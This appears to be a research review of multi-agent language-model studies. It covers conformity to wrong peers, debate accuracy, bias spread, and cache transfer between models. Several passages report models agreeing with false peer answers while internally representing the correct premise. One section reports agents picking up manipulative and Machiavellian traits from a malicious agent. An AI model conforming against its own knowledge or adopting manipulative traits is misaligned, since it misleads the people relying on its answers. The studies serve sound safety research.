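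How often the models gave in also depended on what the peers argued. When the peers conceded the right country but gave a wrong capital, Gemma gave in on 24% of questions and the other three models on at most 8%. When the peers stated a wrong country, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions and the other three, including Gemma, on 49–97%.

The simplest way to decode a middle layer is the logit lens, which treats the layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into token probabilities. Ni and Zou mainly used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which first multiplies the activations by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the last one on average. In the layers they selected in advance, the J-lens often found the original middle step in agents that had given in, while the logit lens rarely ranked it in the top 100 tokens.

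The premise's readout was usually weak. The top 100 is a small part of a vocabulary of 128,000 or more, but when Ni and Zou counted only the top 10, Qwen3.5-4B was the only model in which the original middle step appeared more often than a control entity, by 12 percentage points. Giving in also weakened the readout, to between 6% and 89% of its strength on the same questions when the peers agreed with the agent, depending on the model.

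### Hiding the earlier answer

The agent's first answer stays in its context, so the model could recover "Spain" from its own earlier "Madrid" instead of working it out from the question. Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test with the first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)", and again with agents that had not answered before. The premise columns give the percentage points by which the original middle step appeared in the top 100 more often than a control entity, among agents that gave in:

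| Model | Gave in: answer visible | Gave in: hidden | Gave in: no earlier answer | Premise: answer visible | Premise: hidden | Premise: no earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 85 | 43 | 50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 22 | 29 | 28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 24 | 37 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 3 | 25 | 39 |

All four models still represented the premise when the answer was hidden, so they can compute it from the question alone while giving the majority's answer. Agents gave in on different questions in each condition, so the premise columns cover different sets of questions. On the questions where Qwen3.5-4B gave in under both conditions, hiding the answer lowered the readout by 44 points, so some of the original 85 depended on having the answer in view.

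Qwen3.5-4B had learned every one of these facts, yet its resistance depended mostly on having its own earlier answer in context. That fits the authorship effect in Batra and colleagues' experiments, and the earlier finding that removing Qwen 72B's previous answer made it much easier to persuade. A developer who shortens an agent's history to save space could make the agent much more likely to give way.

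Llama, by contrast, gave in less often when it could not see its earlier answer. This may be because it treats being asked again as a sign that its answer was wrong. Laustsen and colleagues found that a Llama model of the same size often dropped its less common label even when its peer agreed. The format may also have contributed, since the peers' messages appeared in the user's turn for Llama but not for the other three models.

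### Overridden, erased or unused

Several studies have concluded that a model that gives way loses the correct answer. Joswin and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the correct option from the model's activations, on medical questions without hints. On questions where a physician's wrong hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28 of 42, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers call this drop erasure of knowledge.

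An accuracy far below chance shows that the activations have changed, but it is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. A probe trained on questions the model mostly answers correctly may learn to recognise the option the model is about to choose. If it does, it will be wrong nearly every time the model is about to choose the hinted option. The diabetes example is also evidence against erasure, because the model still produced the right physiology.

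Ni and Zou ran into the same problem when they first tried to read the agent's preferred option directly. As a check, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer. They knew that the agent's own letter differed from the reported one, but it ranked first at the chosen layer in 0 of 1,000 cases, so they switched to reading an unstated premise.

Wang and colleagues describe the correct answer as overridden. Using the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that a user's wrong opinion diverted the model's preference around layers 16 to 19, before the correct option had built up a clear lead. They also changed the model's answers by swapping activations at layer 32, but this is the last layer, so the swap is close to replacing the outputs themselves and gives little evidence of where the change begins.

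The studies largely agree on where the shift happens in Llama-3.1-8B, though they variously call these layers "middle" or "late". Joswin and colleagues place it at layer 17, Wang and colleagues at layers 16 to 19, and Kumarappan and Mujoo at layers 14 to 18. They disagree more about what remains after the shift. When Kumarappan and Mujoo restored 100 internal features that the pressure had changed most, the probability of the peers' wrong answer fell by 22 percentage points, but that of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. Most of the difference went to the other wrong options, so the pressure had not simply hidden the correct answer.

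*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. In twelve open-weight models, many of the attention heads that responded most strongly to false statements also responded most strongly when a user stated a false belief. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%. The heads help the model resist, which suggests that it registers errors under pressure. But the overlap between heads is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show that the model registered the error each time it agreed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a similar split in one model between what its middle layers compute and what it outputs.

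These accounts can all be partly right, because they rest on different measurements. The preferred option may change completely at the answer position while the facts behind the original choice remain elsewhere in the activations.

### Why a represented premise is not a belief

An agent that gives in may have been persuaded even if it still represents its original premise, because working out "Spain" may be an automatic part of reading the question. A person who had come to believe that the answer was Rome could still think of Spain on hearing "Sagrada Familia". Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer on average, so if representing a premise showed that an agent believed it, this would show that they had been persuaded.

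Ni and Zou ran a stronger test of whether the premise can still affect the answer. They took agents that had given in and added the J-lens direction for the original middle step to their activations. At the strength that worked best, this made the start of the original answer Qwen3.5-4B's most likely next token in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added an unrelated entity's direction instead. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error just touched. In Gemma the original direction did no better than the unrelated one, at 4% or less, and in Llama it never restored the answer.

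Adding the direction of the original answer worked in all four models, in 66–98% of cases, so the method could change their output. The two Qwen models can apparently still get from the premise to the right answer when the premise is strengthened. This doesn't show that the weaker premise already present was influencing them. The failures in Gemma and Llama don't prove that those models weren't using the premise, since adding one direction at one position may miss how a model uses it. Ni and Zou also did not run this test on Llama with its earlier answer hidden, where its premise was much easier to read.

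A model's correct judgment of a proposed answer may have no effect on the answer it gives. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a proposed answer in one trial and, in another, to solve the same problem with that answer supplied. On logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when checking. Since these were separate trials, a model may not check the answer unless asked. But Llama's activations did contain information about whether the proposed answer was valid, and changing that information barely changed its final answer. The corresponding change did affect Gemma's answer.

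Failing to find a premise is even less informative. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong middle step whatever they believed, Ni and Zou's readout of the original step fell to 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to 4 or less in the other models. These agents had received no argument, so persuasion can't explain the low readings. Llama's reading of 3 points after it gave in to its peers therefore doesn't show that it had accepted their view.

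Developers need to know whether such readings can help an agent resist wrong peers without also rejecting right ones. According to *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, instructions can't do this, because telling a model to favour its own answer makes it reject both. In unscripted debates, Ni and Zou let each agent "vote" for the candidate answer that its activations favoured most. These votes were no more accurate than the agents' stated answers. After one round of discussion, the votes were right 69–79% of the time, compared with 71–81% for the stated answers.

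A more direct test of persuasion would leave the peers' messages in place and ask a different question that depends on the same premise, such as which currency people use in the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. An agent that had accepted Italy as the country should have trouble giving an answer that requires it to be Spain. The currency question would need a different pair of countries, because Spain and Italy both use the euro. None of these experiments includes such a test.

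## Group agreement and the spread of one agent's bias

An answer that three agents agree on deserves more trust than one agent's answer only to the extent that they reached it independently. Suppose each agent is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If they answer independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If two of them copy the first, they always agree, and their answer is right only 70% of the time. When agents have read one another's messages, the accuracy of their unanimous answers usually falls between these two figures.

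### Effective independent voters

Score an agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between two agents' scores across questions. The average score of k agents has a variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, where σ² is the variance of one agent's score. For n independent agents the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally noisy:

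n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is 3 / (1 + 2r) for three agents

Three agents count as three when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. At r = 0.9 they count as 3/2.8, or about 1.07, so the second and third agents add almost nothing to the first.

Language models share many mistakes even when they never communicate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, making the panel worth about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

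Batra and colleagues measured the loss of independence from further communication by comparing three group decisions: the majority of the agents' first answers, the majority after three rounds of debate, and the majority after three rounds of reflection without peers. Debate raised accuracy over the first vote by 1.2 percentage points in Qwen and Gemma, and by 0.5 points in Llama, which could be due to chance. Debating groups were also unanimously wrong more often than reflecting ones, by 3.1 points in Qwen, 3.6 in Gemma and 7.4 in Llama (19.2% compared with 11.8%). These figures cover only questions on which every answer was readable. Including the rest would make debate look about three points better than the first vote, because unreadable first answers count as wrong.

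Most of the new agreement came from minorities joining majorities. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. If the initial majority was wrong, the whole group agreed on that wrong answer after debate in 76% of cases for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, under reflection.

In a longer, twelve-round run, on questions where the agents initially disagreed, 94–99% of debating groups ended unanimous, compared with about 36% of reflecting groups. Three debating agents were then equivalent to 1.02–1.07 independent voters, and three reflecting agents to 1.70–2.10.

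A low number of effective voters is not bad in itself. If one agent has a sound argument and convinces the other two, the three agents' scores become more correlated and the group is better off. But when the number is low, counting the agents' votes after a discussion is nearly pointless. Developers who want to use agreement as evidence should record each agent's answer before it reads the others.

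### When discussion improves answers

Debate uses many more model calls than a single answer does, so a fair comparison is with a method that uses a similar number. The usual choice is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies with this comparison in mind. In one of them, five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% on average for a single answer and 74.7% for a simple vote over the same five agents' first answers.

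Across the eight studies that compared multi-agent systems with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so they don't represent the literature fairly. Still, *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found a similar result in its own experiments. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings with equal token budgets, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the budget was large, since reading peers' messages used a smaller share of it.

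*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for debate with equal compute. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and estimated the computing time of each method. Self-consistency scored 68.7%, and debate with four agents and two rounds scored 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents, in which each layer of models reads and combines the previous layer's answers, scored 71.4%. With 1,000 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of almost three points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over self-consistency could be due to chance.

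The advantage of mixture-of-agents may also depend on the model. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark, it scored 7.2 points lower than self-consistency at an equal number of tokens. Debate scored 1.5 points lower, which could be due to chance, but the debating agents ended up unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions, while five independent answers were unanimously wrong on 2.4%.

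A simple model shows why discussion can help one group and hurt another. Suppose each round corrects a share c of the wrong agents and misleads a share w of the right ones. If a share p of agents is right before a round, the share afterwards is

p + (1 − p)c − pw

Suppose a share p of agents starts with the right answer. After discussion, a share c of the wrong agents switches to the right answer, and a share w of the right agents switches to a wrong one. Discussion then improves the group's accuracy only if p is below c/(c + w). With c = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75, so a group that starts at 60% correct rises to 66%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. In reality, c and w depend on how many peers hold each answer, but in this model a group that starts mostly right improves only if c is larger than w.

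Messages between agents can add information about the answer when some agents have evidence that others lack. If every agent has read the same material, they can't, and debate just uses more computation. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) therefore divided the evidence. Three agents forecast the outcomes of prediction-market questions from up to 20 documents each. All three saw half of the documents, and the researchers divided the rest so that each agent had some to itself. The agents then exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities.

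The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The method scored 0.158 on one set of questions and 0.201 on another, 13% and 18% better than the best of nine alternatives. Most of this improvement seems to come from dividing the evidence among the agents, not from their discussion. Before a final calibration step, the score on the first set was 0.165. It worsened to 0.182 when every agent saw all the evidence and debated in the ordinary way, but only to 0.170, a change within the noise, when the agents kept their private documents and did not talk.

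Hiding the agents' probabilities from each other also mattered. On the first set, agents that all had the same documents but exchanged only arguments scored 0.165, as good as agents with divided evidence, but on the second set dividing the evidence still helped. The nine alternatives were also weak, because always forecasting the first set's average outcome would have scored 0.178 on that set, better than any of them.

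Private evidence helps a group only if agents pass it on. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. The facts given to all five favoured a wrong candidate, while the facts given privately to each favoured the right one. The copies chose the right candidate 18% of the time after debating, compared with 1% for a vote over independent answers that used similar compute. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and a single copy with all the facts scored 92.5%. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases.

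Different models in a group can correct some of each other's mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), mixed teams of small models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of a single model. But the mixed teams scored about one point below a vote over nine independent answers from the same models. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange, which raised average accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%. Accuracy then stayed flat through the fifth round.

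Training models for debate looks more promising. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that a team of two small Qwen models trained this way gained 5.0 points on average from debating. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents learned to state their confidence and to take their peers' into account, and they beat a model trained only to pick the best of several answers. Ordinary chat models lack this training, which may partly explain why they gain so little from debating.

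### A minority that never changes its opinion

In the debates described so far, any agent could change its answer. An agent with a fixed opinion can influence the others without moving toward their views, which makes the asymmetry as large as possible. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) put up to ten such agents in a group of 50 and had the group discuss four policy questions for ten rounds.

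Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The neutral agents, copies of Llama 3.2, started at −1, 0 or 1. In each round, they read everyone's opinion and justification and could change their own opinion by at most one step. The biased agents stayed at +2 but wrote a new justification each round.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same groups through the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard equation for how opinions change in a network:

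xᵢ(k+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k)

Here xᵢ(k) is agent i's opinion in round k, and the weights wᵢⱼ, which sum to 1, determine how much each peer j's opinion counts. The agent's stubbornness is λᵢ. An agent with λ = 1 keeps its starting opinion, and one with λ = 0 adopts the weighted average of its peers' opinions. Berjawi and colleagues call λ "susceptibility", but a higher value makes an agent harder to influence. They set λ to 1 for the biased agents and 0.5 for the neutral ones. A neutral agent that started at −1 and whose peers now average 0.4 would move to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.3. Its starting opinion would continue to pull it toward −1 in every later round.

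These are the neutral agents' average shifts toward the biased opinion after ten rounds:

| Biased agents | Friedkin–Johnsen | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
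| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

In the first row, with no biased agent present, the agents drifted well toward agreement on three of the four topics, so a good part of the shifts in the other rows came from the model's own leanings. The biased agents' effect is clearest on AI regulation, where the shift was almost nothing without them and reached 1.49 when they made up 20% of the group. Most of that increase came with the first six biased agents.

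The claim that language models amplify a minority's influence more than the classical model predicts is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the choice of λ. With ten biased agents, each neutral agent has 39 neutral peers and 10 biased ones. If the neutral agents start at an average of 0 and weight all peers equally, their average m settles where

m = 0.5 × (39m + 10 × 2)/49

which gives about 0.34, somewhat less than the 0.47 from the researchers' simulations. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.05 would bring the equation's result after ten rounds to about 1.49, the same as the language models' shift on AI regulation. The experiment therefore shows that these agents gave little weight to where they started, which the equation can describe perfectly well.

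Other models may be harder to influence, since those in Qian's debates rarely switched options. But the two results don't conflict, because no member of those small groups had a permanently fixed opinion.

### Which networks limit a biased message

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, studied bias introduced once rather than by a lasting source. Five agents, all copies of one model, judged 1,000 people in each of three datasets, predicting for instance whether a person earned over $50,000. The researchers replaced one or more agents' replies with a decision based only on the person's sex, along with a stereotyped justification. Afterwards, those agents answered normally. The researchers then counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

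These are the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the more easily influenced models:

| Network | Whose reply they replaced | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (everyone reads everyone) | One to three agents | Few |
| Fully connected | Four agents | 12% |
| Mesh (each agent reads three others) | Four agents | 10% |
| Star (four agents around a central one) | The central agent | 27% of the outer agents', 22% of its own |
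| Star | One to three outer agents | Almost none of the central agent's |
| Chain (each agent reads the one before it) | The first agent | 25% of the second agent's |
| Chain | The second agent | 32% of the third agent's |

An agent that reads several peers can weigh the biased message against the others, but an agent in a chain reads only one peer. The effect of the bias usually faded as a message passed along the chain, so a biased reply near the end was more dangerous than one at the start. The majority vote in the first two networks also gave some protection. In one mesh setting, 10% of individual decisions changed, but only 5% of group decisions did.

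The networks also differed in when agents made their first decision. In the fully connected and mesh networks, agents whose replies the researchers did not replace decided before reading any other agent's reply, whereas in a chain, every agent after the first read its predecessor's reply before deciding. Some of the protection in the two dense networks probably comes from this early decision, since earlier experiments showed that a model can hold strongly to its own words. The same tendency may explain why, in those networks, the agents whose replies the researchers replaced changed more than the agents that only read the replacements.

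A dense network also gives little protection against a source that keeps repeating itself. All 50 agents in Berjawi and colleagues' experiment could read one another, and a lasting 20% minority still swayed nearly everyone. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Dense discussion also reduced three agents to barely more than one effective voter in Batra and colleagues' debates.

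Agents can change their decisions without moving toward the bias. Qwen3-8B's decisions mostly moved toward it, while random replies made them less stable without pushing them in that direction. In chains, Gemma-4-12B changed many decisions in no consistent direction, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B tended to move away from the bias. An audit that only compares error rates for men and women could miss this instability. In one chain, up to 20% of Gemma-4-12B's final decisions flipped while the gap in error rates barely changed. The agents' explanations aren't a reliable check either, because Qwen3-8B sometimes explicitly rejected reasoning from gender and still reversed its decision in the biased direction.

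### Unwanted traits after a conversation

Agents can also pick up broader tendencies from one another. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which they talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after each game, the researchers asked the agents yes-or-no questions about statements that express traits such as agreeableness or a willingness to manipulate people. They tracked an agent with an ordinary system prompt as it played against either two agents with the same prompt or one benevolent and one malicious agent.

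The malicious player made a large difference in Llama-3.3-70B. Scores for four antisocial traits rose by about 11 percentage points on average against ordinary players, and by 35 in the mixed group. In DeepSeek-V3.2 they rose by 14 and 23 points. But Qwen2.5-72B became less antisocial on most of these traits in both settings, and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed. The rise against ordinary players shows that competition alone can shift the answers, so only the difference between the two settings is evidence that traits spread from other players. The agents answered with the game still in their context, so the study does not show whether the change would last without it.

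Repeating the system prompt before every turn usually made things worse. This may be because the prompt described the agent as "a competitive game player" and said nothing about being considerate. Chang and colleagues had more success with an addition to it. They first identified traits that the agent showed strongly before the game, then reminded it of statements expressing those traits. Unlike a steering vector, this needs no access to the model's activations. These are the changes for Llama in the mixed group, in percentage points:

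| Trait | No intervention | Prompt repeated | Prompt and trait statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −32 | −46 | −6 |
| Belief that the ends justify the means | +31 | +37 | +20 |
| Machiavellianism | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Psychopathy | +35 | +46 | +1 |
| Willingness to manipulate people | +38 | +40 | +15 |

Across all four models, adding the trait statements worked better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 cases. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the trait statements came from the same collection as the test questions. An agent that has just read that kindness is important may agree with similar statements without behaving differently. The agents' results in the games are a more independent measure. In three of the four models, agents with the trait statements won more often than agents with only the repeated prompt. This suggests the statements did not make them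 easier to exploit, though it doesn't show that they cooperated more.

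## Passing internal states from one model to another

In a debate, agents write out their answers and read each other's. An engineer who runs two models can instead copy part of one model's internal state into the other. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys systems that do this with embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), hidden states (the residual-stream vectors that leave a layer) or the KV cache.

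Many of these systems pass the KV cache, because it holds everything a model uses from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. At each layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The keys and values of past tokens don't change, so the model stores them in the KV cache. Another model that receives this cache may not need to process the original text.

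A cache is also far larger than the text it was computed from. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and for every token each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece, so the cache holds 73,728 numbers per token. Much of this may be redundant or useless to the receiving model.

### Two copies of the same model

The simplest case is the one that Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, describe, in which both agents run the same model. Suppose agent A has read a task and written a draft, 300 tokens in all, while agent B has read only its own 50-token instructions. At every layer, the program joins the two caches, with B's entries first:

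K = [K_B ; K_A] and V = [V_B ; V_A]

The program must now correct the positions of A's tokens. These models mark a token's position by rotating its key through angles proportional to that position, a method called rotary position encoding. The key of A's tenth token has the rotation for position 10, but in the joined cache it is at position 60. Rotations add up, so the program only has to rotate each of A's keys by the angles for another 50 positions. Values are not rotated, so they stay as they are.

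B then generates text as usual. It compares the query for its next token, at position 351, with all 350 stored keys, and adds that token's own key and value to the cache.

B using A's keys and values is similar to B reading A's text, but not identical. Above the first layer, A's keys and values depend on everything A had read before them, including A's own instructions. If B had read the same text, its keys and values would have depended on B's instructions instead. Jin and colleagues assume this difference is small, and only when both agents have the same weights and position encoding.

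### What breaks when the models differ

Two models may differ in number of layers, number of heads or vector length. Their tokenizers may split the same text differently, so the twentieth entry in one model's cache covers different letters from the twentieth in the other's. Even when the shapes match, the same vector coordinate represents different things in the two models.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have caches of the same shape, which allowed Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, to put one model's cache straight into the other. Both models read the same multiple-choice question, and the receiver answered from a blend of the two caches:

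fused = θ · source + (1 − θ) · receiver

At θ = 1, the source's cache completely replaces the receiver's. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 4B model scored 83.5% with the 8B model's cache and 87.0% with its own. The 8B model scored 39.2% with the 4B model's cache and 91.2% with its own. Two smaller Qwen3 models that also share a shape scored no better than chance with each other's caches. Similar training may explain why the 4B model could use the 8B model's cache at all, but not why the swap worked so much better in that direction.

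Blending worked better than replacement. With θ = 0.5, the 4B model's score on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, rose from 78.0% to 86.6%, above the 8B model's own 85.0%. However, 0.5 was the best θ on the test questions themselves. The θ that did best on separate training questions gave 84.4%, which closed most of the gap between the two models. The 8B model gained at most one point from the 4B model's cache. Khare scored only the probabilities of the answer letters, so the receiver never had to write longer text from a blended cache.

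### Fitting a mapping between two caches

The usual remedy is to fit a mapping from the source's cache to the one the receiver would have computed from the same text. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, use a linear mapping. For each layer of the receiver, they pick the source layers that predict it best, undo the rotation of their keys, and join the keys for each token into one long row x. The predicted key for one of the receiver's heads is

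k = xW + b, with W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X contains these rows for about 128,000 tokens of web text, and Y contains the receiver's unrotated keys for the same tokens. Both have their averages subtracted. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. The program then rotates k to the right position for the receiver. Values have a separate mapping and are not rotated.

Qwen3-32B kept 97.6% of its normal accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, when it received internal states from Qwen3-14B. Llama 3.1 70B kept 72.8% when it received them from the 8B model, but only 18.2% on the mathematics word problems of GSM8K. The receivers in two pairs of Ministral models kept 42% and 44%, most of which they could have achieved by guessing.

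The direction of transfer mattered here too. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending of a passage, the 70B Llama kept 94% of its accuracy with the 8B model's cache. The 8B model kept only 37% of its accuracy with the 70B model's cache, so it can't have scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. In Khare's 4B and 8B pair, only the transfer from large to small worked, so neither direction is easier in general.

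How closely the mapping fits the receiver's cache does not reliably predict whether it will work. Across twelve directed pairs, the share of variation in the keys that the mapping explained correlated at −0.20 with the accuracy kept on HellaSwag. This is because attention uses a key only through its product with a query. An error e in the mapped key changes the score to q·(k + e) = q·k + q·e, so an error perpendicular to the queries has no effect, while one of the same size along them changes every score. Comparing the outputs of attention instead gave a correlation of 0.57, which is better but still not strong for twelve cases. Replacing the linear mapping with a small neural network raised the two failing Ministral pairs from 59% and 68% to above 90% on HellaSwag.

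Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found an even larger gap between how closely mapped hidden states matched the receiving model's own and how much they helped it. Their linear mapping from Pythia-160M to the receiver, Pythia-410M, produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the receiver's own. Without any transfer, the receiver answered 8.8% of 396 multi-step questions correctly. Adding a little of the mapped vector at one layer made no reliable difference, and replacing the receiver's vector with it lowered accuracy to 0.3%.

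The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised accuracy only to 0.8%. Vectors mapped from the wrong question did about as well, at 0.6%. When the researchers passed the receiver's own vectors through the same code, accuracy stayed at 8.8%, so the code wasn't at fault. There was little to gain from a transfer, because these models could barely do the task and both had read the question. Still, the experiment shows that very similar activations can be unusable.

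### Six directed pairs of Qwen3 models

In a study first released in June 2026 and updated in October, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, trained nonlinear mappings in both directions between Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also trained one from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B. After undoing the rotation, the mapping computes a key for one head in layer l of the receiver as

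k = γ · [W₂ · GELU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂]

Here z is the source's key from a fixed matching head in layer round(l · L_source / L_receiver), where L is a model's number of layers. If the source has 40 layers and the receiver has 36, the receiver's layer 18 uses the source's layer 20. GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that training can lower for less useful heads. Each head has separate weights for keys and values. Because Mistral and Qwen split text into tokens differently, the researchers matched their caches only at positions where a token ends at the same character in both.

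Training began with 30,000 steps in which the mapping learned to reproduce the receiver's own cache. In another 2,000 steps, it learned to make the receiver write correct solutions to mathematics and science questions, and the receiver could see the question itself only half the time. At test time the source read the question but wrote nothing. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

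| Source → receiver | Receiver alone | Question seen: text | Question seen: cache | Question not seen: text | Question not seen: cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B → 8B | 49.2 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| 8B → 4B | 44.2 | 63.2 | 83.4 | 69.4 | 81.6 |
| 4B → 14B | 46.4 | 77.8 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| 14B → 4B | 44.2 | 60.2 | 82.6 | 66.6 | 64.0 |
| 8B → 14B | 46.4 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 70.4 | 65.0 |
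| 14B → 8B | 49.2 | 73.0 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B → 4B | 44.2 | 46.2 | 79.6 | 34.6 | 54.4 |

The last column is the clearest evidence of transfer, because a receiver that has not seen the question can learn about it only from the cache. Scores depended more on which two models were paired than on which one sent the cache. On GSM8K, receivers that had not seen the question scored 91.4% in both directions between the 4B and 8B models, and between 82% and 84% in every pair that included the 14B model. The 4B and 8B models may have scored higher together because they have the same number of layers.

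Caches also beat text on most multiple-choice questions that the receiver had not seen, but that comparison is unreliable because the text messages from Qwen models probably left out something the receiver needed, such as the answer options. Receivers given text from another Qwen model scored 19–28%, about the rate for guessing, while Qwen3-4B reached 75% on ARC-Challenge with text from Mistral, a weaker model.

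When the receiver had seen the question, the cache raised its score by over 30 points, but the choice of sender made little difference. The 8B receiver scored 82.0% with the 4B model's cache and 81.4% with the 14B model's. Mistral's text lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.4% to 72.3%, while its cache raised it to 90.4%. A better sender should have helped more if these gains came from the sender's knowledge, so much of the improvement probably came from training the mapping on similar problems. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test not used in training, text did better than the cache in all six Qwen pairs.

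Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the cache in transfers between two copies of Qwen3-4B. When the receiver was given the question separately, it scored 88.3% on GSM8K with only 10 of the 288 key-value heads, compared with 91.7% with the whole cache. When the cache was its only source for the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 heads.

In a further test, two agents each read a document before the question was asked, and a third agent combined their caches to answer it. With 8B sources and a 4B receiver, 56.0% of answers were exactly right, compared with 35.9% when the 4B model read all the documents itself. With 14B sources, only 39.1% were exactly right. These mappings, too, had 5,000 steps of training on the task, while the 4B model that read the documents itself had none.

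### Does the receiver use what the source sent?

A receiver may score better after a transfer without using the cache's content, because any well-formed cache might have helped. To check for this, Cheng, Das and Ramnath deliberately gave receivers the wrong caches in their audit, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (August 2026). They mainly tested LatentMAS, a published system in which agents running the same model pass their caches down a chain. Its developers report an average gain of 2.8% over a text-based version.

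In one test, only the source read four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver then had to say which of four names keeps a given word. In another, the agents answered ordinary benchmark questions that both could read. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, as percentages of correct answers:

| What the receiver got | Private facts | Medical exam questions (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|
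| The right cache | 100 | 75.2 |
| The cache for another question | 11.1 | 74.8 |
| A cache with irrelevant facts in place of the private ones | 24.3 | – |
| A cache of the same size filled with zeros | 1.8 | 60.5 |
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | – | 0 |
| No cache | – | 64.2 |

The receiver clearly used the private facts when it needed them. After a swap with another question's cache, about 64% of its answers were the ones that question's facts implied, which is why it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. With the right cache, three of the four other models also had near-perfect scores, and Mistral-Nemo-12B scored about 85%.

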